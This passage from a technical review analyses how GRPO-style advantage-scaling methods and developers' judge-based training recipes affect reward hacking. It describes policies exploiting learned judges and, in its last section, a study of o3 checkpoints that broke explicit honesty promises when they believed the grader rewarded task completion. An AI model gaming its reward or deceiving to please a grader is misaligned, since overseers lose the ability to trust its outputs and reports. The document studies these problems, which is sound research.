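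Much of Darling's advantage over standard GRPO came from this change rather than from its diversity reward. Removing the division alone accounted for 3.8 of Darling's 6.4-point gain on AlpacaEval and 7.0 of its 7.7-point gain on Arena-Hard. The diversity reward mattered much more for the number of distinct answers, and it worked best without the division. When all eight rollouts differ in meaning, only their quality scores separate them. The division probably hurts because it gives such a group as much total weight as one with a single original answer and seven duplicates.

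These results show better final quality, but they don't show less reward hacking. The comparison covers only finished policies, so it can't distinguish a policy whose quality peaked and fell from one that improved slowly. GPT-4o may also share some of the reward model's preferences.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *GOPO*. Reward models learn from comparisons, they argue, so the order of two scores is more reliable than the distance between them. Their method discards the distances. If $k_i$ is the rank of rollout $i$ in its group, with 1 for the highest reward, the advantage is

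$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(k_i-1)}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, GOPO's advantages run from +2 to −2 in equal steps of about 0.57, so one extreme score can no longer dominate the group. But the top and bottom scores get +2 and −2 whether they are 1.0 and 0.0 or 0.81 and 0.79. GOPO therefore keeps the amplification of small differences that Li and colleagues removed. Neither study compares the two methods directly.

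Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and to chat. GOPO produced higher rewards than GRPO on both training and validation prompts throughout training. GPT-5, acting as the gold evaluator, compared answers from the two policies after equal numbers of training steps. GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62% across checkpoints and sampling temperatures, where 50% is a tie. At the end of training, it averaged about 54% over the 18 combinations of model, task and temperature. The confidence intervals come from sampling answers repeatedly, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

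Choi and colleagues also compared the final GRPO policy with the GOPO checkpoint whose validation reward matched GRPO's best. GOPO usually reached that reward in about half as many steps. The GOPO checkpoint won between 50% and 53% of comparisons in the five settings. At equal reward, the two methods produced answers of roughly equal quality, so there is no sign that GOPO made the reward a better guide to quality.

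GOPO's speed may also come partly from its larger advantages. In a group of eight, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO. With AdamW, this difference acts mainly like reducing the KL penalty's coefficient by about a quarter. GOPO policies did move away from their starting point faster, so comparisons at equal step counts are between policies at different distances from it.

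Ties are a further difficulty with generative judges. A scalar reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, but a judge that awards whole marks often does. If seven of eight rollouts earn 1 and the code breaks ties arbitrarily, those seven receive advantages ranging from +2 to −1.43 despite their equal scores. Averaging the tied ranks would be much more sensible, giving each success +0.29 and the failure −2.

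### Discounting unreliable scores

Removing the scale treats all scores in a group as equally reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the reward model to predict a range for each score. The model estimates several quantiles of the rating an answer would receive and uses the median as the reward. A separate set of labelled answers determines how wide the range must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time. The width gives an estimate $n_i$ of the noise in each score.

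To compute advantages, the method first subtracts the average noise variance from the variance $\sigma^2$ of the group's rewards. What remains is an estimate of the real differences in quality, with standard deviation $s$:

$$s^2 = \max\big(0,\ \sigma^2 - \mathrm{mean}(n_1^2,\dots,n_G^2)\big) + \zeta$$

Here $\zeta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{s}$$

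If all scores are equally noisy, the formula gives GRPO's advantages multiplied by roughly $s/\sigma$, not ordinary GRPO as Pan and colleagues write. This factor corrects the excess weight that normalisation gives to noisy prompts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the advantages shrink by only 3% when real quality has a standard deviation of 0.20, but by about 80% when that figure is 0.01.

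It is less effective at correcting the signs of advantages. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Suppose the reward model estimates a noise standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 2 for the other three. The padded answer's advantage falls to +0.38, but the useful answer's stays negative, at −0.20, because the unreliable 20 still counts fully in the mean and keeps it above 8.

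The noise estimate also has problems. For a normal distribution, a central 90% range is about 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645. This doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the variance. A wide range may also mean that people disagree about an answer, even if the model estimated their median rating accurately. A narrow range does not protect against a new exploit, because the calibration set comes from the original data, not from the answers the policy learns to write.

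Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on fixed datasets. On the half of HelpSteer answers with the lowest uncertainty under each method, their model explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. The gains on two other datasets were 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points. They say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they trained no policy in the experiments, so they measured neither a training reward nor a gold score.

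### Reversing fragile signs

An error matters most when it changes the sign of an advantage. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) introduce SignCert-PO, which calculates how much the reward model would have to change before a rollout's advantage changed sign.

The calculation is simple for a scalar reward model, whose last layer multiplies a list of features $h_i$, computed from the answer, by a list of weights $w$. With centring alone, the advantage is $A_i = w\cdot(h_i-\bar{h})$, where $\bar{h}$ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change in $w$ that can bring the advantage to zero has length

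$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i-\bar{h}\rVert}$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_i$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error that the developer wants to guard against. This is the same as

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i - \epsilon\,\lVert h_i-\bar{h}\rVert\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)$$

This method shrinks some advantages and reverses the sign of others, although Ono and colleagues describe it as down-weighting fragile rollouts. If it subtracts 0.5 from the magnitude of every advantage, for example, advantages of +1.0, +0.1, −0.1 and −1.0 become +0.5, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.5. The rollout just above the mean is then discouraged almost as strongly as the worst one. In each batch, the algorithm chooses $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of advantages change sign, which was 40% in the experiment with the largest gain.

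The experiments measured reward hacking with a gold evaluator, which was either a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. A smaller proxy reward model was trained on the gold evaluator's preferences and used to train the policy. The next table gives the percentage of final answers that the gold evaluator preferred to a reference answer. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation or by length. Values after ± are standard deviations over three seeds, and entries without ± come from a single run.

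| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | AdvPO, 47.0 ± 2.6 | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | BSPO, 78.3 ± 0.7 | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | AdvPO, 69.1 | 72.0 ± 4.2 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | AdvPO, 90.0 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
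| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | UWO, 38.3 | 48.6 ± 2.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | AdvPO, 48.6 ± 0.9 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

AdvPO lowers rewards where the reward model's training data suggest that its scores are uncertain. BSPO discourages outputs that the original policy was very unlikely to produce. UWO averages the scores of three reward models and subtracts a penalty when they disagree.

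With the Pythia 1B policy, Dr. GRPO's training reward kept rising while its gold score collapsed. SignCert-PO avoided the collapse, and fewer of its advantages had the wrong sign according to the gold model. SignCert-PO also did better with two other evaluators. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, its summaries beat the references 78.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Dr. GRPO. With Gemma 3 27B, the win rates were 43.7% and 13.3%. This is fairly strong evidence that misalignment fell in that experiment.

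The 39-point gain overstates SignCert-PO's advantage over a run stopped at the right time. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% at its best checkpoint, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO, so perfect early stopping would have reduced the gap to about six points. Early stopping needs a gold evaluator during training, but SignCert-PO also needs one in practice, because Ono and colleagues used gold scores on the evaluation prompts to choose each method's settings.

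Those settings had a large effect. The table below shows results for two policies trained to write summaries, at different shares of reversed signs. Proxy accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with the gold evaluator on pairs of the policy's own answers, averaged over training.

| Share of signs reversed | Pythia 1B: gold win rate (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B: gold win rate (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B: proxy accuracy (%) |
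|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 21.0 | 66.9 | 65.8 |
| 10% | 20.3 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| 20% | 30.1 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| 30% | 49.8 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 60.1 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 53.4 | 53.6 | 71.7 |

The setting that rescued the Pythia policy lowered the Qwen policy's score by almost seven points. The reward model also became more accurate as the Qwen policy got worse. Fewer sign errors don't guarantee higher quality, because a cautious policy can keep producing answers that the reward model ranks accurately without learning to write better ones.

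SignCert-PO also failed in two other tests. With a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), the gold reward collapsed under both methods. When Ono and colleagues trained the Pythia reward model on 2.3 million pairs, 20 times as many as in the main experiment, it overfitted. Dr. GRPO then scored 64.1%, while SignCert-PO scored between 43.0% and 56.1% across the settings tried. With half as many pairs, SignCert-PO scored higher than Dr. GRPO at every setting. Each comparison on these larger datasets used a single run.

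It isn't entirely clear why the method works when it does. In the paper's toy example, exploits have unusual features, so the formula identifies them. In the Pythia run, unusual features played a smaller part, and the method mainly reduced or reversed the advantages of answers scoring close to the group mean. A simpler version that ignored the features still scored 54.3 ± 2.5%, achieving about 85% of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO. If advantages are normally distributed, this simpler rule with 40% of signs reversed removes about 42% of the push towards higher reward. Weaker optimisation may therefore explain part of the benefit, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it, because raising the KL penalty didn't take Dr. GRPO to as high a gold score.

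The simpler version needs only scores, so developers could use it with a generative judge. The full version needs the reward model's features and a linear final layer. A judge that scores an answer by its log-odds of "Yes" over "No" has such a layer, but the calculation is less direct for a judge that writes a rationale and then a mark. Both versions assume that errors occur mostly near the group mean. If a judge consistently gives a padded answer a very high score, that answer's advantage is large and hard to reverse.

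### Correcting for estimated error rates

Judges that pass or fail answers make two kinds of error, and a developer can estimate how often each occurs. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) use these rates in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the reward model accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. They replace each observed reward $r$ of 0 or 1 with

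$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If the errors are random, the average of $\hat{r}$ equals the true reward. For example, if the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The corrected rewards are 1.29 and −0.14, and their average, weighted by those probabilities, is 1.

Under Dr. GRPO, however, this correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$, because the experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts and subtracting the group mean removes the $\rho^+$ in the numerator. With AdamW, this has nearly the same effect as reducing the KL penalty's coefficient.

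The correction can still help. Random errors weaken the reward signal while the KL penalty stays the same, so the policy settles closer to its starting point than it would with clean rewards. The paper's theory describes this effect, and the correction restores the balance between reward and penalty. But a developer could do the same by weakening the penalty, without estimating any error rates. If the judge has an exploitable flaw, a weaker penalty would also let the policy move further towards exploiting it.

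El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on small policies, using reward models for maths and code. The gold measure was whether the answers were correct, which avoids the problem of shared preferences. The scaling factors in this table follow from their estimated error rates.

| Policy and task | Reward model | Factor | Accuracy without correction (%) | With correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
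| Qwen3 0.6B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, maths | AceMath 7B | 1.70 | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, maths | AceMath 7B | 1.70 | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, code | Mistral 7B | 4.22 | 9.01 | 10.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, code | Mistral 7B | 4.22 | 8.55 | 8.68 |

The main results have no error bars, but another experiment in the paper indicates the noise level. It applied the reward correction to standard GRPO, where, as the paper explains, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction exactly. The corrected and uncorrected runs should therefore have had identical advantages, yet their accuracies were 72.82% and 76.47% with the first reward model, and 73.13% and 72.37% with the second. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the first result as evidence that the reward correction also needs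 a variance adjustment. Unless the training code differed in some other way, the 3.65-point gap is a difference between equivalent runs. Only the two larger gains for Llama on maths clearly exceed that gap.

In the experiments with artificial errors, the Dr. GRPO correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, across five models and two sets of maths problems, which is evidence of some real effect. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on corrected rewards reached 71.04%, although 10% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones had received the wrong reward. The same model trained on perfect rewards reached 65.69%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A less favourable explanation is that the KL penalty was too strong to begin with, so larger advantages would have helped even without errors.

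For standard GRPO, the full method also estimates how much the true rewards vary within a group and divides by the square root of that estimate, which changes each group's weight. Accuracy rose by 2.65 and 2.81 points with the two reward models for maths, again less than the gap between the equivalent runs. The adjustment can also go wrong in small groups. By the paper's estimates, AceMath accepts 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. If it accepts six of eight rollouts, the formula gives a success rate of 124% and a variance of −0.22. All eight answers are probably correct and the two rejections are errors, so the group should have no weight. But the algorithm replaces the negative variance with a small positive number and divides by its square root, which can give the group a very large weight.

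The error rates may not hold for long either. To estimate them, the researchers took correct answers and spoiled half of them by changing numbers or inserting bugs. A policy makes different mistakes, and it can learn to make the ones that the reward model accepts, as the policies in Wang's experiments did. Updating the rates wouldn't solve this, because every rollout for a prompt gets the same correction, whether or not it was wrongly accepted.

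### Raising the baseline

*CoRPO* keeps GRPO's group mean when it exceeds the pass mark and uses the pass mark otherwise:

$$b = \max\big(\text{pass mark},\ \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

While most answers fail, an answer has to pass to receive a positive advantage. Once the average answer passes, an answer again has to beat the average. Training can therefore keep improving answers that already pass. A fixed pass mark would reinforce any passing answer, even one worse than the policy's usual output.

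On average, this changes the direction of training only slightly, because each rollout can affect the baseline only through its share of the group mean. In a group of eight, the difference between two answers' rewards shrinks by at most an eighth, so the better-scored answer still ranks higher. The practical differences come from training on small samples. CoRPO pushes more strongly against failed answers and less strongly towards successful ones, which its developers argue preserves exploration.

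CoRPO does not stop training from encouraging a bad answer that the judge passes. Suppose the pass mark is 0 and a group of answers scores −0.8, −0.7, −0.8 and +0.3, where the last answer is wrong but persuasive. Before scaling, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +0.8 and CoRPO gives it +0.3. The smaller advantage is an improvement, but the wrong answer is still the only one that training encourages.

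The experiment used verifiable rewards to train Qwen3-8B as a judge that rates pairs of solutions to maths or coding problems. Models trained on code with CoRPO did better on maths than those trained on code with GRPO, and CoRPO also did better on code when the models were trained on maths. This is useful evidence about generalisation, but the experiment did not train a policy under a judge, so it did not test whether CoRPO would make a policy exploit a learned reward less.

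### Changing the reward instead

Ono and colleagues include a direct comparison between changing the advantages and repairing the reward. Off-policy corrected reward modelling retrains the reward model during the run so that it stays accurate as the policy's answers change. On summaries with the Pythia 1B policy, they retrained it after every 100,000 samples. The gold win rates were:

| Advantages | Fixed reward model | Retrained reward model |
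|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 57.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 62.3 |

The two methods did about equally well on their own, and combining them added little. They probably prevented the same collapse in different ways. Retraining with ordinary advantages did only slightly better than the 55.8% scored by the best checkpoint of the run with a fixed reward model. The results with retraining come from a single seed, so the differences between the three better results in the table aren't reliable.

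If a policy finds an answer that the reward model consistently overrates, retraining the reward model can lower that answer's score, whereas advantage scaling still uses the wrong score. This experiment couldn't fully test that benefit. Retraining is costly, however, and requires information that reveals the error.

Some changes to the reward make results worse. UWO, which penalises disagreement between three reward models, lowered the Pythia policy's win rate to 6.1 ± 3.6%, below the 15.7% it had before reinforcement learning. Using larger reward models didn't help. In one example, a user wanted to know how to let someone down gently, and the policy's summary was mostly the word "help" repeated. A penalty for disagreement doesn't apply when the reward models all make the same mistake.

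Li and colleagues saw another exploit when they rewarded new word sequences on maths problems. The policy added comments on how hard the problem was, or text in other languages. Its average accuracy over four competition benchmarks was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a diversity reward. Rewarding solutions that differed in meaning raised accuracy to 26.9%. On chat prompts, however, the word-sequence reward gave the highest Arena-Hard score of any version, so GPT-4o's judgements there did not show that the reward was easy to exploit.

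### Comparing the methods

In the table, "misalignment fell" means that the gap between the reward and a gold measure narrowed. A better final score alone doesn't count.

| Method | What it changes | Error it can correct | Gold measure | Did misalignment fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the standard deviation | weight of each group | too much weight on noisy, closely spaced scores | GPT-4o comparisons | not measured; final quality rose |
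| GOPO | size of advantages within a group | extreme scores in the right order | GPT-5 comparisons | no sign of it; quality was about equal at equal reward |
| Uncertainty-aware advantages | weight of groups and single rollouts | noise that the reward model can predict | none for a policy | not tested |
| SignCert-PO | size and sign of single advantages | wrong signs, mostly near the group mean | larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | yes for Pythia 1B, with settings chosen by gold score; no gain for one Qwen policy |
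| Noise-corrected Dr. GRPO | one factor for all advantages | a reward signal too weak for the KL penalty | correct answers | not shown; accuracy rose, but tuning the penalty might do the same |
| CoRPO | baseline | positive advantages for answers scored as failures | correctness of solutions that the trained model rated | not tested under a learned reward |
| Retrained reward model | the reward itself | wrong scores for new kinds of answer | larger reward model | probably, from one run |

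## What developers of large models report

The controlled experiments so far mostly trained policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger models instead publish technical reports, which usually describe one recipe and the model it produced. Such a report can show that a choice worked well enough to ship, but not that it caused the result, because the data, the rewards and the model usually changed at the same time. Developers also tend not to publish recipes that failed, so agreement between several reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

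### DeepSeek: from exact checkers to a self-judging policy

According to Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and cost. For open-ended questions, however, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had already described using DeepSeek-V3 as its own judge, with voting. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, about level with the best version of GPT-4o at 86.7. A majority vote over six samples raised its score to 89.6, with the largest gain on reasoning pairs (84.3 to 89.2).

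DeepSeek-GRM was a dedicated judge that, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor, writes principles and critiques and then votes over several samples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, reports using the policy itself as the judge. Rule-based checkers and test cases still score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers dropped scalar reward models and had the policy grade its own rollouts using rubrics. They used reinforcement learning to train the same network to write and to judge. They say that the model's reasoning ability carries over to its judgements and that a small, diverse set of human annotations is enough.

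This design could let the judge adapt as the policy's answers change, which a frozen judge can't do. But if the model has learned something false, the error will probably affect both its answer and its grading of that answer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust but doesn't compare them with a separate judge's scores.

The self-judged reward also affects the final model only indirectly. GRPO trains specialist models in different domains, and more than ten of these then teach a single model through on-policy distillation. The student writes an output and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each token. The report mentions GRPO settings close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work but does not give an advantage formula.

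A common shortcut in distillation treats the log-ratio of the teacher's and student's probabilities for the sampled token as that token's advantage. The developers write that this gives noisy gradients and often destabilises training, so they match the teachers' probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead. This gives reason to expect smoother training, but it doesn't show whether the teachers' rewards were sound.

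### The Kimi judges

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes a similar arrangement in more detail. The model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt and then, acting as a critic, compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics cover general values, some are specific to a type of instruction, and one set is meant to prevent reward hacking. For tasks with complex instructions, a separate check detects answers in which the model claims to have followed an instruction but hasn't.

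The critic keeps learning during the run from the policy's rollouts on prompts with checkable answers. The developers expect its better judgement on those tasks to carry over to subjective ones such as creative writing. That isn't guaranteed, since the judge that Xu and colleagues trained on reasoning pairs became less accurate on helpfulness and safety. The K2 developers credit their method with improvements in creative writing and other areas, but they don't describe a run with a frozen critic that would isolate its effect.

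The report does give the training objective. For each prompt $x$, the algorithm samples $K$ answers $y_i$ and minimises the average of

$$\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the group's mean reward and $\tau$ controls how far the policy may move. At the start of an update the two policies are equal, so the logarithm is zero and the gradient weights each answer by $r-\bar r$. This is an advantage with centring and no division by the standard deviation.

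As training on the batch continues, the logarithm grows and the push weakens, reaching zero when the answer's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}$. If $\tau$ were 0.1, the target probability would be about 1.1 times the old one for an answer scoring 0.01 above the mean, and about 20 times the old one for an answer scoring 0.3 above it. Small differences in score therefore lead to small changes, which limits the damage from a noisy critic but does not reduce the effect of a consistent bias in its scores.

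*Kimi K3* (2026) presents a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its judge is an agent that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They do not explain how the ranking becomes an advantage. They, whose own method calibrates a judge's probabilities before using them as rewards, add that none of the reports on DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 shows whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

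### A judge whose rollouts usually agree

The fullest account comes from a smaller developer, the Indian company Gnani.AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The team also trained a generative judge and used it to train a policy. They released neither, so these experiments lack even the modest evidence of quality that a release would provide. The report does, however, include several failures.

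The judge started from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. It reasons about two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, then ranks one above the other. Much of its training data came from 98,327 labelled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the answers, and Gemini Flash labelled each pair on a seven-point preference scale. Every pair appeared in both orders during training.

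The GRPO reward has these parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking the labelled winner higher | +4 |
| Error in the ranking, $d_r$ | $-1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r)$ |
| Errors in the two helpfulness scores, $d_1$ and $d_2$ | $-0.6\,[H_1(d_1)+H_1(d_2)]$ |
| Scores that contradict the ranking | −0.5 |
| No readable verdict | −8 |

Here $H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which is $d^2/2$ for errors up to $\delta$ and $\delta(|d|-\delta/2)$ for larger ones, so a single large error doesn't dominate. For readable verdicts, the algorithm limits the total to between −6 and 4, then adjusts it so that the judge's rankings across a batch are distributed more like the labels.

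In 78% of groups, every rollout picked the same winner. A reward for the verdict alone would give no signal in those groups. The error terms still separate the rollouts, because judgements that pick the same winner can differ in their distance from the labelled scores. Even when every rollout picks the wrong answer, training can favour the one closest to the labelled scores. Raj and colleagues call these terms calibration, but the terms measure distance from labelled scores, not whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

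Dividing by the standard deviation would have magnified these small differences. For example, four rollouts might all pick the labelled winner, with three matching every label exactly and earning 4, and the fourth missing one helpfulness score by one point and earning 3.7. Centring gives the fourth an advantage of about −0.23, which the division turns into −1.73. If the fourth had picked the wrong winner and earned 0, centring would give it −3, but the division would again give −1.73, penalising the wrong verdict no more than the one-point scoring error.

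Raj and colleagues therefore centred the advantages without dividing them, so the sizes of the reward terms in the table determine what the judge learns first. A tool-calling model trained without the division failed to learn its output format, but its format reward was small compared with its other reward. Here the penalty for an unreadable verdict is the largest term, so the same failure is less likely.

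The reasoning is sound, but Raj and colleagues report no ablation comparing the judge with one trained using the division. They report that the scores kept getting closer to the labels after accuracy had stopped improving, as one would expect if most groups contain no disagreement about the winner. They exported the checkpoint from step 100 because both measures got worse later.

Advantage rules also differed between runs in the same project:

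| Run | Baseline | Division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 specialists | GRPO, formula not given | not stated |
| Kimi K2 | group mean | no |
| Gnani judge | centred rewards | no |
| Gnani released policy | mean of the other rollouts | yes |
| Gnani policy with added Indian-language rewards | mean of the other rollouts | yes, but never by less than 0.05 |

The minimum in the last row serves a similar purpose to dropping the division. In that run, which used groups of eight, a rollout that scores 0.01 above the group mean gets an advantage of at most 0.23, however close together the other rewards are. None of these reports isolates the effect of the choice it describes.

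### How good the judge was

Raj and colleagues compare their judge with a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model based on Qwen3. The scores are as published, except for the averages in the fifth row, which are calculated from the four rows above.

| Test | Gnani judge, 26B | Qwen3-based judge, 235B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 84.4 | 81.4 |
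| RM-Bench, safety | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Average of the four subjects | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 86.4 | 77.4 |
| RM-Bench, published overall score | 90.8 | 87.3 |
| JudgeBench subset | 88.3 | 87.4 |

The smaller Gnani judge's published lead over the larger judge is 3.5 points, nearly all of it from the hard pairs, where the better answer has the less appealing style. But averaging the scores by subject gives a lead of only 0.2 points. The larger judge's average is the same whether taken by subject or by difficulty, while the Gnani judge's two averages differ by 3.3 points. The two judges' scores may weight the subjects differently, in which case their hard-pair scores aren't comparable either. It is safer to conclude that the smaller judge roughly matched the larger one.

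The judge's JudgeBench score fell to 83.7 when outputs were limited to 4,096 tokens, because some ended before the verdict. Nobody has tested the judge against human preferences in Indian languages, which was its main purpose.

### What the policy gained and lost

To train a policy under this judge, Raj and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and arranged them in a ring, comparing each answer only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 judge calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, so a judge that always picked the first would give every answer one win and one loss. However, a mediocre answer between two poor ones looks good. The account of this stage doesn't specify how the algorithm scaled the advantages.

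The policy improved on several benchmarks with checkable answers, including LiveCodeBench (up 13.2 points), MMLU-Pro (8.8) and GPQA Diamond (5.8). Some of the improvement may come from the policy finishing more answers, since empty and unterminated outputs became rarer on most of the benchmarks where the researchers tracked them.

The policy also got much worse at tasks that need a short, exact answer. F1 fell by 24 to 38 points on questions whose answer is a phrase from a given text. The policy usually still gave the right phrase, but now put it inside a sentence. The decline in translation was more serious. When asked to translate into English, the policy wrote in the Latin script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead.

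These losses can also occur without a judge. The released model, trained on four tasks with mostly exact rewards, began answering questions about Indian-language texts in English. The share of English answers rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. None of the rewards depended on the output language, and English outputs happened to earn more on average. In both cases the reward left out something users care about, and no change to the advantages could have restored it.

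The judge also could not assess the model's hidden reasoning, because it saw only the final answer. Raj and colleagues first added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept rising. A target range for length still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous length limit.

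An attempt to anchor the policy with exact rewards failed partly because of a form of advantage scaling. The researchers used the judge for 70% of prompts and exact checkers for maths and multiple-choice questions for the other 30%, and their algorithm discarded any group with equal rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all 16 rewards are equal with probability

$$p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$$

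The chance that all the exact rewards in a group are identical is 44% at $p=0.95$ and almost zero at $p=0.5$. The filter, which was meant to remove uninformative groups, removed 35% to 49% of the groups with exact rewards but none of the judge's groups, because the judge's forced rankings always produced some difference. This shifted weight from the exact rewards to the judge, whose differences may have been noise, and made the actual mixture about 80:20. Raj and colleagues stopped the run after 30 steps.

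The developers used another method, distillation from the policy's parent (the version from before judge training), to recover 81% of the losses across six benchmarks, although the distillation prompts included no translation or phrase-extraction tasks. Distillation kept all of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gains in code and maths, but it lowered some other scores, including instruction following by 2.6 points.

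Averaging the policy's weights with its parent's recovered only 41% of the phrase-extraction loss. Moving the weights further in the direction of judge training increased that loss by about a third. Smaller steps would probably have done less harm, but repairing most of the loss required information that the judge's reward didn't contain.

### Siding with the grader

Longer training can also change how a model responds to beliefs about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured how often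 each copy broke an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% when the grader supposedly rewarded completion and 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, they were 87% and 9%. Preferences about coding style showed a similar trend on average over 14 evaluations, though its strength varied. A model that acts on what it thinks the grader rewards might look for a judge's biases rather than find them by chance. The study did not test advantage scaling, so it doesn't show whether a different formula would have slowed this change.
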